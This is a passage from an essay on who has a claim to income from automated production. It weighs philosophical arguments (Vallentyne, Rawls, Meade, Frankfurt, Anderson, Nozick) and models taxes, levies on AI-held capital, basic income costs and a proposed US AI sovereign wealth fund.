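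Rents could grow as machines take over more work. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), this happens only if automation still frees resources after people buy more in response to lower prices. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to earn nearly all income if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world, but think the resources' share may stay low for a long time before that. For now, common ownership of nature supports only a small payment to everyone. Vallentyne accepts that full self-ownership implies no initial duty to help others, so people whose payment didn't cover their needs would have no further claim on machine output.

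Libertarians who side with the owners reject the premise that mankind owns the earth in common, which Narveson (2013) calls untenable in *Jan Narveson’s Comment on Peter Vallentyne*. Vallentyne had argued that ownership can include a duty to pay. For example, a woman could give her husband land on condition that he pays part of its rental value to her children each year. This shows that such ownership makes sense, but not that nature comes with a similar condition. Vallentyne concedes in Liberty Matters (2013) that the hard part is to justify one set of property rights over another.

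Another critic in the same debate objected that resources get their market value from people's ideas about how to use them. Sand, for instance, was worth little until engineers learned to make glass and later chips from it. Replying in Liberty Matters, Vallentyne accepts this account of market value but denies that it affects who may claim the resource. He is right that the sand is still natural. But if its high price comes from knowledge, a claim to that price depends on who should inherit the knowledge, and common ownership of nature can't settle that.

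### Rawls, Meade and who owns the machines

The American philosopher John Rawls treated society as a system of cooperation and asked what rules would be fair to all its members, without making any claim about who first owned the earth. Under his "difference principle", inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. By this principle, people who live on equal payments from machine income should get the largest payment the economy can sustain, which may be much less than an equal share of output.

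The size of that payment depends on how owners respond to taxes. Suppose capital income falls by $\varepsilon$ per cent whenever the fraction that owners keep falls by 1 per cent. At a tax rate $t$, revenue is proportional to $t(1-t)^{\varepsilon}$, which is highest when

$$t = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The best rate for the worst-off is 80 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, and 50 per cent if it is 1. It falls to 25 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 3, the figure Korinek and colleagues assume for the response of capital to its price. Economic rent doesn't shrink when governments tax it, so $\varepsilon$ is zero for rent, and under the difference principle the worst-off could claim practically all of it. The share of AI income that is rent therefore matters as much for justice as for tax policy.

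*Social Justice and Economic Systems* (O'Neill 2022) explains that Rawls rejected even a welfare state that guarantees everyone a decent minimum, because a few people would still control the economy and much of politics. Rawls saw two acceptable alternatives. In a "property-owning democracy", ownership of productive capital is spread widely, and inheritance is not allowed to concentrate it again. Under "liberal socialism", society owns the capital, but firms compete in markets and their workers may elect the managers.

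Rawls took the idea of a property-owning democracy from the British economist James Meade, who was already worried about automation. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) pointed out that a wage both shows employers how scarce labour is and gives workers an income. On the sugar island of Mauritius, these two functions had come into conflict. The elimination of malaria had cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand, and the number of workers was due to rise by half in 15 years. Firms could employ them all only at very low wages, which would give nearly all of the island's income to a few "sugar barons", while high wages would leave many people without work.

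Automation could create the same conflict without population growth, since cheap machines lower what firms will pay for human work. Meade imagined a few extremely rich owners served by an impoverished population of butlers and kitchen maids, and called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". He proposed letting wages fall to their efficient level while ensuring that everyone also had income from property. According to *Philosophy and Public Policy after Piketty* (O'Neill, 2017), Meade wanted to keep the welfare state, spread private wealth through heavy taxes on inheritances and gifts, and have the state hold investments for the public.

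Meade doubted that income tax alone would be enough. The blog post *Meade on property* (2018) quotes him as writing that the necessary rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and would still not equalise property. Shareholders can also vote at company meetings and don't have to rely on next year's legislature for an income.

No country has tried a full property-owning democracy. *Defining property-owning democracy* (2021) objects that philosophers describe the system more by its results than by its policies, and that existing welfare states already debate or use several of Meade's proposals. *The robustness critique of property-owning democracy* (2021) adds that capital is valuable only as part of a productive plan, so taxing it systematically destroys wealth instead of spreading it. This problem is serious if a family has to break up a firm to pay its inheritance tax, but less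 serious if a large AI company's shares pass from one investor to a million citizens, because the data centres and the managers' plans can stay the same.

Rawls's emphasis on cooperation makes it hard to justify a share for people who contribute nothing. *Philippe Van Parijs Replies* describes an objection to basic income from Elizabeth Anderson and William Galston, who base justice on reciprocity and think people who can work should help those in need. Critics can reasonably object to someone who refuses a job and lives off others, but this objection no longer applies when machines do all the work, because there are no workers to exploit and no jobs to refuse.

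### Luck and inherited capital

Many people accept large differences in income because they think talent and effort deserve a reward. Inherited wealth has always been hard to justify this way. O'Neill cites Thomas Piketty's example from Balzac's novel *Père Goriot*, in which a cynical man tells a poor law student that study and talent will get him nowhere and that he should marry an heiress.

Full automation would make the student's position permanent, since he could no longer earn a fortune even in principle. Trammell and Patel expect income to have almost nothing to do with merit by then. AI systems would choose the investments, so skill at investing would stop mattering too, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never earn it back.

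Size alone already improves investment returns. According to Piketty's figures, which O'Neill reports, the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 per cent a year after inflation and costs between 1980 and 2010, while endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to about $18 at the higher rate and $6 at the lower. Large endowments can hire better managers, but they can afford to because they are already rich.

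Van Parijs extends the argument from inheritance to opportunities in general. People don't deserve the country, family or job market they are born into, so he regards a tax on high pay as a fee for using an opportunity they got by luck. The owners of AI companies are lucky in this sense too, although founders who risked their savings and worked for years have a better claim than their grandchildren will.

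Showing that an heir doesn't deserve a fortune doesn't show that anyone else deserves it. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people should share equally whatever nobody deserves. With that premise, the argument also applies to people who aren't rich heirs, because being born in a wealthy country is luck too. An American who used it to claim part of a billionaire's inheritance would have to accept a similar claim on their own wealth from someone in Malawi.

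A taxpayer might still prefer to target inheritances for practical reasons. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of the money people leave behind is money they hadn't spent because they died earlier than expected. A tax on it probably does less to discourage saving than a tax on living owners.

### Whether it is enough to have enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that inequality isn't bad in itself, and that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Paine similarly didn't mind how rich some people became, as long as nobody was miserable as a result.

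On this view, the human share can fall a long way without wronging anyone. Suppose a decent life costs $30,000 a year and the economy produces $90,000 per person. Guaranteeing everyone a decent life takes a third of output. If output rises tenfold and the cost stays the same, the guarantee takes only 3.3 per cent. The cost could rise, though, if AI systems or their owners bid up the price of land and energy.

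Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that justice is about how people treat each other, and that it should end oppression and let everyone take part in society as an equal. In Anderson's view, money matters mainly because people who have too little, or far less than others, end up under someone else's control. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes a related view, that respect is a relationship between people and can't be distributed like income.

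The two views differ on a population that is rich but powerless. A small group of owners might pay every citizen $200,000 a year, while the citizens can't vote the owners out, take them to court or earn a living any other way. Frankfurt could say that the citizens have enough and therefore have no complaint about the owners' greater wealth. For Anderson, the citizens are dependents, however comfortable, and the owners wrong them by ruling over them.

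Frankfurt's view is less complacent than this example suggests, because having enough presumably includes being able to count on having enough next year. If the owners could cut the payments whenever they liked, the citizens would need some power over the owners to be secure. Frankfurt and Anderson therefore still disagree only if the payments are permanently guaranteed. In that case, a follower of Frankfurt can be satisfied, but Anderson would still object that other people make all the important decisions.

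This objection has some force because, as Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, work provides status, social contact and bargaining power as well as income. A payment that replaces only the income leaves the other losses in place. But equal standing doesn't clearly require any particular share of output. Votes, courts and public control of important companies might protect it even if most people owned little. If Rawls is right that concentrated wealth tends to give its owners control of politics, those protections won't last unless people also own a substantial part of the capital.

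### What the owners can say

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that the justice of a distribution depends only on how it came about. People are entitled to what they fairly acquired from nature or received from someone who was entitled to it. If a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, he may keep the $250,000, however unequal the result. By the same reasoning, if an AI company's engineers accepted their salaries, its suppliers sold it chips and its customers chose to subscribe, the profits belong to its shareholders, whether or not they deserve their good luck.

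Nozick's own theory could support some claims by people other than the owners. It requires compensation for past injustice, so authors would have a claim if a company took their work in violation of their rights. It also includes a version of the "Lockean proviso", John Locke's condition that whoever takes land from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version, a person's ownership must not leave others worse off than if the resource had stayed unowned.

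AI companies can easily meet Nozick's condition that ownership not leave others worse off. He gave the example of a researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher takes nothing from the sick, who would have had no drug without him. An AI company can say the same about its model, and it can add that workers who lose customers to a better competitor have no right to those customers. But Nozick also held that someone who owns the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. If AI companies bought up so much land and energy that other people couldn't feed themselves, they would resemble the owner of the water hole.

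Vallentyne shows that Nozick's proviso could support a basic income, since almost everyone loses something through other people's ownership of land. If my owning land costs you $100 and your owning land costs me $50, we could both pay into a fund that gives each of us at least $50. Vallentyne expects most libertarians to prefer that I pay you the $50 difference, in which case only people who lose on balance would have a claim.

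Some economists defend owners' claims to output by pointing to what their property produces. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (2025) quotes the principle "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces", which would give the owners of fully automated factories everything those factories make. But the fact that output would fall without a machine doesn't show that the machine's owner produced that output. Simon objected that the principle also assumes perfectly competitive markets in which nobody benefits from other people's knowledge without paying for it.

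The most practical argument for giving owners a share is that somebody has to pay for the machines. Trammell and Patel think full automation would weaken this argument in one way and strengthen it in another. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work, so it would matter less if high taxes discouraged it. But growth would come mainly from reinvested capital income, so taxing that income would slow growth more than it does today.

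Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year and owners reinvest half of what they keep after tax. With a 10 per cent tax, capital grows by 9 per cent a year, and with a 30 per cent tax by 7 per cent. If people spend all the revenue, the higher tax pays them three times as much at first, but the lower tax pays more after

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 1.09 - \ln 1.07} \approx 59 \text{ years}$$

People alive today would mostly prefer the higher tax, and their grandchildren would mostly prefer the lower one. The conflict disappears if the government invests part of the revenue, because capital can then grow as fast as before, but under public ownership. The need for investment therefore limits how much people can consume, but it doesn't determine who should own the capital that investment produces.

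### How the claims compare

Arguments from nature, luck and need cover everyone on earth, even though Paine planned a separate fund for each country. Rawls applied the difference principle only within a society, and the case for equal standing is strongest among people who live under the same institutions. The contribution argument could cover one nation or all of humanity, depending on which inherits past knowledge. The amounts in the table come from the estimates and examples above, and they can't be added together because the claims overlap. If AI systems turned out to have moral claims of their own, all of these human claims would have to accommodate them.

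| Argument | Who may claim | Against whom | Roughly how much | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Contributors everywhere, or all members of one society in Simon's version | AI companies, or everyone with a high income | From 9% of a model's income to 90% of all income | Models need little human text, or past knowledge is free for anyone to use without payment |
| Common ownership of nature | Everyone on earth | Owners of land, energy sources and minerals | About 5% of world income; 15–20% of GDP in rich countries, before the cost of public services | Whoever first claims a resource owes nothing to others |
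| Difference principle | The worst-off citizens | Owners of capital | 25–80% of ordinary capital income and nearly all rent | Higher taxes would leave the worst-off poorer in the long run |
| Property-owning democracy | Citizens | Holders of large fortunes | Enough capital for everyone to have a real income from it | Spreading ownership destroys much of its value |
| Luck | Everyone on earth | Heirs and other lucky owners | Up to all inherited wealth | Owners can be entitled to things they don't deserve |
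| Sufficiency | Everyone on earth who lacks enough | Anyone with more than enough | The cost of a decent life: 33% of output in the example, or 3% after tenfold growth | Everyone already has enough, securely |
| Equal standing | Mainly citizens | Whoever has unchecked power over them | No fixed share, but limits on concentrated control | Votes and courts protect people who own little |
| Entitlement | Owners in any country | Governments and all the claimants above | Everything they acquired justly | They used stolen inputs, or their ownership leaves others worse off |

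## Taxes, public shareholdings and dividends

People's claim on machine output is worth only as much as their government can collect and pay out. Governments in rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing people's pay, and that revenue shrinks as machines take over the work. They could instead tax consumer spending, AI services or capital, or own part of the AI industry and pay out their share of the profits. The best choice depends on how much money workers would need and whether people still consume most of what the economy produces.

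### How much redistribution workers would need

A smaller share of a larger economy can still be a larger income. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* uses this fact to estimate what it would cost to keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. The baseline is an economy in which output per person grows by 2 per cent a year and workers receive 60 per cent of it. If ten years of AI make GDP $m$ times as large as on that path, and labour's share falls to $\lambda$, the necessary transfer is

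$$\frac{\text{transfer}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{0.6}{m} - \lambda$$

If AI raises growth to 5 per cent, for example, $m$ is 1.34, and labour's share can fall to 45 per cent before workers as a group lose anything. The table shows the blog's three scenarios. The last column adds the transfer that would keep workers' share of GDP at 60 per cent.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer that preserves workers' income | Transfer that preserves their 60% share |
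|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | 8.6% of GDP |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

The 5.3 per cent in the last scenario looks small because the standard is low. Workers would have the total income they could have expected in an economy less than half the size, and the owners of capital would get all the extra growth. That might satisfy someone who only wants everyone to have enough, but it wouldn't satisfy Simon, who thought that most income comes from inherited knowledge and that this knowledge belongs to everyone.

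Transfers become expensive if AI replaces workers without adding much output. If growth rose only to 3 per cent but labour's share fell to 40 per cent, workers would need about 14 per cent of GDP in transfers.

Totals also hide gains and losses among workers. For Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, the formula gives a transfer close to zero, although compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take about 9 per cent of GDP. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyses transfers from workers whose pay AI raises to workers whose pay it lowers. The necessary tax rate starts at zero, rises as the losers' wages fall, and depends on the relative size of the two groups. Most US workers have cognitive jobs, so in the extreme scenario a minority of workers would have to support the majority. Capital owners, who get nearly all the gain, could pay more easily.

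Marginal Revolution suggests compensating workers partly by cutting federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 per cent of GDP, and taxing consumption instead. This would help people who still had jobs. People who had lost theirs would pay the new tax without gaining from the cut, so they would need direct payments as well.

### Why taxes on wages run out

ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, doubts that AI will destroy the tax base. In its model, tax revenue would fall only if labour's share dropped sharply from one year to the next, because economic growth would offset a smaller drop. With 5 per cent growth, for instance, total pay holds steady even if labour's share drops from 57 to 54.3 per cent in a year.

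But revenue that held steady would soon be too low, because government spending tends to grow with the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that US federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for sixty years. Most federal spending outside Social Security and health care has also shown no trend relative to GDP, over periods of thirty to sixty years.

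Relative to output, revenue from wage taxes has a ceiling. Korinek and Lockwood calculate it for the first of their two stages, when labour matters less but people are still the main consumers. A higher tax takes more from each dollar of pay but also makes people work less. If $\lambda$ is labour's share and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the rate that raises the most money is $1/(1+\varepsilon\lambda)$, and it brings in

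$$\frac{\text{maximum revenue}}{\text{output}} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\varepsilon\lambda}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the most a wage tax can raise is 46 per cent of output when labour's share is 60 per cent, 18 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and just under 5 per cent when it is 5 per cent. The tax rate that raises the most revenue rises towards 100 per cent as labour's share falls, because lost working hours then hardly reduce output. But a wage tax cannot collect more than total wages, so its revenue tends to zero as a share of output. US governments currently raise about 25 per cent of GDP in taxes. If labour's share fell below about 29 per cent, no wage tax could raise that share of GDP, although wage-tax revenue in dollars might still be growing.

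### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of tax revenue during this first stage. They calculate that a tax of about 37.5 per cent on everything people buy could replace all current US taxes.

They prefer taxing consumption to taxing the normal return on capital because a consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Suppose savings earn 5 per cent a year, so that $100 buys goods worth $100 today or $432 in thirty years. A 25 per cent consumption tax reduces these amounts to $80 and $346, so waiting still multiplies what the saver can buy by 4.3. A 30 per cent tax on capital income doesn't change what the saver can buy today but cuts the later amount to $281, which makes saving less attractive.

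A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth. The 25 per cent tax takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or an inheritance, so it works like a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 per cent levy on existing wealth. In an economy without wages, only the levy on wealth remains. Korinek and Lockwood show that a government could then make everyone's consumption nearly equal by setting the rate high enough. At 900 per cent, a shareholder who spent $1,000 would get goods worth $100, and the other $900 would fund equal payments to everyone.

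Nobody expects to collect a 900 per cent consumption tax, because people would buy on the black market or make more things at home long before the rate got that high. If such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on the normal return to capital is worth the slower growth it causes. They would tax economic rent heavily in any case, including income from radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce.

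The United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate an average federal rate of about 15 per cent on the capital income that AI would generate for the richest fifth of households, whose overall average rate is 25.9 per cent. In their most drastic scenario, AI makes GDP 35 per cent higher after thirty years and all the extra income goes to capital. Federal debt would then be lower than projected by 49 per cent of GDP. If the same households received the extra income as a mixture of pay and capital income, debt would be lower by 94 per cent of GDP. The shift from labour to capital would therefore eliminate about half of the budget improvement.

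Congress could narrow the gap with existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite proposals to raise the corporate tax rate and to end the rule that cancels the tax on a lifetime of capital gains when the owner dies. Higher rates would discourage some investment and drive some abroad.

### Taxes on tokens, robots and computing power

Other proposals would tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood group them by whether they tax what people consume or the capital used to produce it.

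| Tax | What it falls on | While people consume most output | Once AI systems absorb most output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | People's spending on AI services | Works like a sales tax | Misses what AI systems use themselves |
| Robot services tax | People's spending on robot cleaning, care and so on | Works like a sales tax | Misses what AI systems use themselves |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Deters useful investment | Reaches AI-held capital |
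| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Deters useful investment, but may protect some jobs | Reaches AI-held capital |

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on each sale of tokens, the small units of text or data in which AI companies measure use of their models. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, which would help countries that use AI but don't host AI companies.

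Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies can misreport how many tokens a customer has used, and propose that cloud providers check the counts. A provider would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's internal workings. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a flat tax per token would charge some speakers more than others. How the scheme would cover people who run models on their own computers is not yet settled, because no cloud provider sees their usage.

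A more basic problem is that the tax's two aims conflict. Irwin and colleagues present it as a kind of robot tax, which should stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims clerks with an AI service would therefore pay no token tax, although a robot tax is supposed to influence exactly this decision. The exemption also keeps the tax base small. If people spent 2 per cent of GDP on AI services directly, a 10 per cent tax would raise 0.2 per cent of GDP.

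Robot taxes influence the decision to automate, while taxes on profits may not. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for the economy as a whole. Suppose a firm would gain $10,000 by automating a job. A 30 per cent tax on profits leaves it with $7,000, so it still automates. A charge of $12,000 per robot would stop it. In the model, a basic income doesn't change the decision either. A robot tax is therefore better for slowing automation, though a profit tax is better for raising money. Korinek and Lockwood add that steering technology towards helping workers stops working once machines have made most labour nearly worthless.

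In the long run, the base of a token tax may shrink relative to the economy. Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to earn almost all income eventually, so they conclude that only policies that target hardware ownership or income can keep reducing inequality. A tax on AI services alone would eventually collect almost nothing compared with output. The decline might be slower in practice, because the price of a token also covers the chips and electricity that produce it, so a token tax would also tax some hardware income. It would not apply to hardware whose tokens nobody sells, such as a data centre that runs its owner's robot factories.

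### Harvesting AI-held capital

A consumption tax has a similar gap. The founder in the first section earns a billion dollars and spends ten million, so the tax applies to only 1 per cent of her income. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, most income in the economy likewise isn't spent on consumption, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less for later.

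Suppose AI-held capital starts at $K$ and would multiply by $G$ each year without the levy. If the government takes a fraction $\tau$ every year and people consume the proceeds, their consumption after $n$ years is

$$c_n = \tau\, G K\,[(1-\tau)\,G]^{n}$$

Korinek and Lockwood measure well-being by the logarithm of consumption, so that doubling a person's consumption is worth the same whether they are poor or rich. They also multiply each year's well-being by $\beta$ compared with the year before, because people care less about the distant future. Adding up all years and dropping everything that doesn't depend on the levy leaves

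$$\ln \tau + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\ln(1-\tau)$$

which is highest when

$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

The best levy therefore takes a share of AI capital each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 per cent.

The result does not depend on the growth rate. Faster growth raises the return to leaving capital alone, but it also means that people in the future will be rich anyway, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly.

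If AI systems hold capital of 100 that would grow by 9.5 per cent a year without a levy, an annual levy of 4 per cent pays people about 4.4 in the first year, and the payment then grows by 5.1 per cent a year. A 10 per cent levy pays about 11 at first but shrinks the capital, so from the sixteenth year it pays less than the 4 per cent levy. A 1 per cent levy eventually pays the most of the three, but only after about 45 years.

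The levy would also slow the growth of AI-held capital relative to human-held capital. In the example from the third section, human-held capital grows by 2 per cent a year and AI-held capital catches up after about 65 years. If the levy reduces the growth rate of AI-held capital by four percentage points, catching up takes about 136 years. Korinek and Lockwood's formula applies the levy after each year's growth, which reduces the growth rate slightly more and extends the time to about 153 years.

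AI-held capital still eventually overtakes human-held capital, because the formula maximises what people consume and does not account for who controls the rest. A levy of just under 7 per cent would permanently hold the AI share at its starting level of 1 per cent. People who cared about control as well as consumption might prefer the higher levy and accept slower growth in their payments.

Consumption might also be a reason to prefer a higher levy. If extra consumption loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, there is less reason to save for a rich future. Using a standard estimate of this effect, Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which capital grows by 20 per cent before tax and the best levy is about 11 per cent. For capital that grows by 9.5 per cent, the same formula gives a levy of 6.4 per cent, which would delay the crossing by roughly nine centuries. A levy of 4 per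 cent is therefore nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

Corporate income tax would be a natural starting point, because it already applies to legal entities that aren't people. Today's version lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital, but a harvesting levy would have to tax that return. The government could also take nearly all of any rent above it. The model also assumes that the AI entity spends the same fraction of its output whatever the tax, never hides anything, and has no interests that count morally. An AI-driven institution that could move its assets or influence lawmakers would pay less than the formula implies.

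### What a basic income would cost

A government could pay out the money as a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for every American, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That nearly equals all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Redirecting money from existing benefits would cover part of the cost but shift support from poor, elderly and disabled people to healthy adults without children, many of them on middle incomes.

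Some economists would make payments only to people who work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as structure in their own lives or social ties that help others.

The payment also has to grow. If output per person rose tenfold from $90,000, a fixed payment of $15,000 would fall from 17 per cent of output per person to less than 2 per cent. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

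In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Aran Nayebi estimates how productive AI would have to be before taxes on its profits could pay for a basic income of $12,000 a year for each adult, which would cost 11 per cent of GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 per cent of all tasks, that running costs use up 60 per cent of AI income, and that the government captures 14.5 per cent of the rest, in line with the effective rate of federal corporate tax. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as today's automation. If the government captured 33 per cent, 3.2 times would be enough. Raising the share further has less effect, and even full nationalisation would lower the threshold only to about 1.6 times.

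These thresholds are less reassuring than they look, because raising the target revenue takes about 17 times as much AI income. Under Nayebi's assumptions, 40 cents of each dollar of AI income is left after costs, and the government gets 14.5 per cent of that, or 5.8 cents.

| Share of net AI income the government captures | Target | Nayebi's productivity threshold | AI income required |
|---|---|---|---|
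| 14.5% | 11% of GDP | 5.6 times | 190% of GDP |
| 14.5% | 5% of GDP | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
| 33% | 11% of GDP | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
| 33% | 5% of GDP | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

At the current rate of capture, paying for this basic income would require AI income equal to 190 per cent of GDP. AI income is part of GDP in Nayebi's model, so no improvement in AI could make this possible. Even at a capture rate of 33 per cent, AI would have to earn most of the income in the economy, which is hard to reconcile with machines doing 42 per cent of tasks. These figures support Nayebi's main conclusion, that institutions matter as much as capability, more strongly than the published thresholds suggest. Running costs also matter a great deal, since the 190 per cent would drop to 76 per cent if they fell to zero.

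In Nayebi's model, competition between AI companies makes a basic income harder to fund because it reduces the profits a government can tax. Nayebi doesn't conclude that monopoly is good, since customers lose from it in other ways.

Governments can capture capital income by owning investments as well as by taxing it. Based on its 9 per cent corporate tax alone, the United Arab Emirates' threshold would be 7.7, higher than that of the US. But Abu Dhabi, its richest emirate, also owns large investment funds, so its government receives far more of the country's capital income than the tax alone would provide.

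### Owning the companies instead of taxing them

Public ownership can take two forms. An AI wealth fund is a publicly owned fund that holds shares in AI companies for the benefit of citizens. Universal basic capital gives each person an equal holding of income-earning assets, usually one they can't sell. Growiec and colleagues count universal basic capital among the few policies that would keep working under full automation, because people would own part of the hardware that earned nearly all the income.

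Dynan and colleagues give several reasons to prefer ownership to a tax on the same profits. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off the public's shares would be harder politically and legally. People may see a dividend as earned and a benefit as charity. Companies also work hard to shrink the profits they report to the tax office, but they do so to leave more for their shareholders, who would include the public.

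Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings in AI companies as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but workers keep their jobs and don't need much help. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should be worth a great deal just as tax revenue from wages collapses. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps the companies' profits low. Restrepo's model suggests that the income would then go to the owners of chips and power supplies, so a fund would need to hold those as well.

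How the government gets the shares matters as much as what it does with them. If it borrows to buy them, it makes a leveraged bet on the stock market. Share prices already reflect expected profits, so the public gets a large windfall only if AI proves more profitable than investors expect. A growing part of the industry is in private companies, where a public fund would have to invest as venture capitalists do and accept some conspicuous failures.

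Giving the shares to individuals raises the question of whether they may sell them. Someone behind on the rent would have good reason to sell, and after a few years much of the capital might return to its previous owners. Dynan and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which each person gets a claim on a public fund at birth, can't sell it or borrow against it, and receives an income from it in old age. This keeps people from losing their claim, but they might not feel that they own it. In either version, shares issued by an AI-driven institution are worth little if nobody can make it pay a dividend.

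### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of large AI companies, which would have to pay it in shares. Sanders previewed the bill in a Senate speech on 1 June 2026 and released the text on 18 June, Thomson Reuters reported.

According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the tax would apply to companies with AI sales of $200 million a year. It would cover AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, including much of the hardware that Growiec and Restrepo expect to earn most of the income. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a stake only in the AI part.

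Sanders put the fund's value at $7 trillion, based on June 2026 valuations. WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) reports that a 5 per cent annual dividend could initially pay more than $1,000 per person. That dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. But Roll Call (2026) adds that the fund would also pay for education, health care and housing. Payments of $1,000 each would leave about $10 billion of the annual dividend for these services.

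The sum is a little over 1 per cent of GDP, which is small compared with the estimates above. A fund that paid everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate would need about $100 trillion.

Paying out 5 per cent is also difficult when AI companies reinvest most of their earnings. If they paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the cash. Selling 5 per cent of its holding every year would reduce the public's stake in the companies from 50 per cent to less than 25 per cent within 14 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose by more than about 5 per cent a year, but the public would be giving up control to finance them.

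Control is one of the bill's main purposes. The president would nominate seven members of an Independent Commission for Democratic AI from bipartisan lists from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. If each share carried one vote, half of the shares would let the commission block any proposal that needed a majority, but not pass one that all other shareholders opposed. Many technology founders hold shares with extra votes, so the commission's power would depend on which class of shares it received.

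This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the government would regulate companies whose profits its citizens depended on. If a safety rule reduced the fund's value by 10 per cent, everyone's payment would fall by about $100 a year, and voters might blame the regulator. The commission would face the same conflict whenever a harmful product was profitable. Dynan and colleagues note that people who worry about political interference, or about officials enriching themselves, would want a public fund to stay out of company decisions. A passive fund would avoid some of these dangers, but it would have no power to block company decisions.

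The payments would be risky too, because the fund would hold shares in a single industry. If AI shares fell by half, a dividend set at 5 per cent of the fund's value would also fall by half. A broader fund would pay steadier dividends but provide less of the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe.

The bill also requires someone to decide which businesses are AI businesses, a task that Dynan and colleagues call daunting. If a search engine uses a language model to answer questions and sells advertising beside the answers, it is hard to tell which part of its profit comes from AI. Companies would have a strong incentive to book profits in the part of the business that the public doesn't own.

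Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. In theory, a one-time levy on existing wealth doesn't discourage investment, because nothing owners do afterwards can change what they owe. Korinek and Lockwood accept this but consider such levies impractical, since a government that has taken half of an industry once can hardly convince investors that it won't do so again. A promise never to repeat the tax would be especially hard to believe if AI kept growing and new companies earned most of the profits.

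WinBuzzer expects the bill to struggle to pass soon. Dynan and colleagues discuss smaller steps that would be easier to reverse. The government could start by buying a modest amount of stock and buy more if capital's share of income grew. Congress could also pass a law now that would start purchases automatically once that share crossed a set level. Waiting for clear evidence is risky because the people who gain most from AI might by then be powerful enough to prevent any change. But an automatic rule needs a single official measure, and current estimates of US workers' share of income range from 50 to 68 per cent, depending on what counts as income.

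## Claims between countries

Each tax and fund in the previous section belongs to a single government, which would pay the money to its own people. Senator Sanders's fund, for example, would pay only Americans, so a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI model would get nothing from it.

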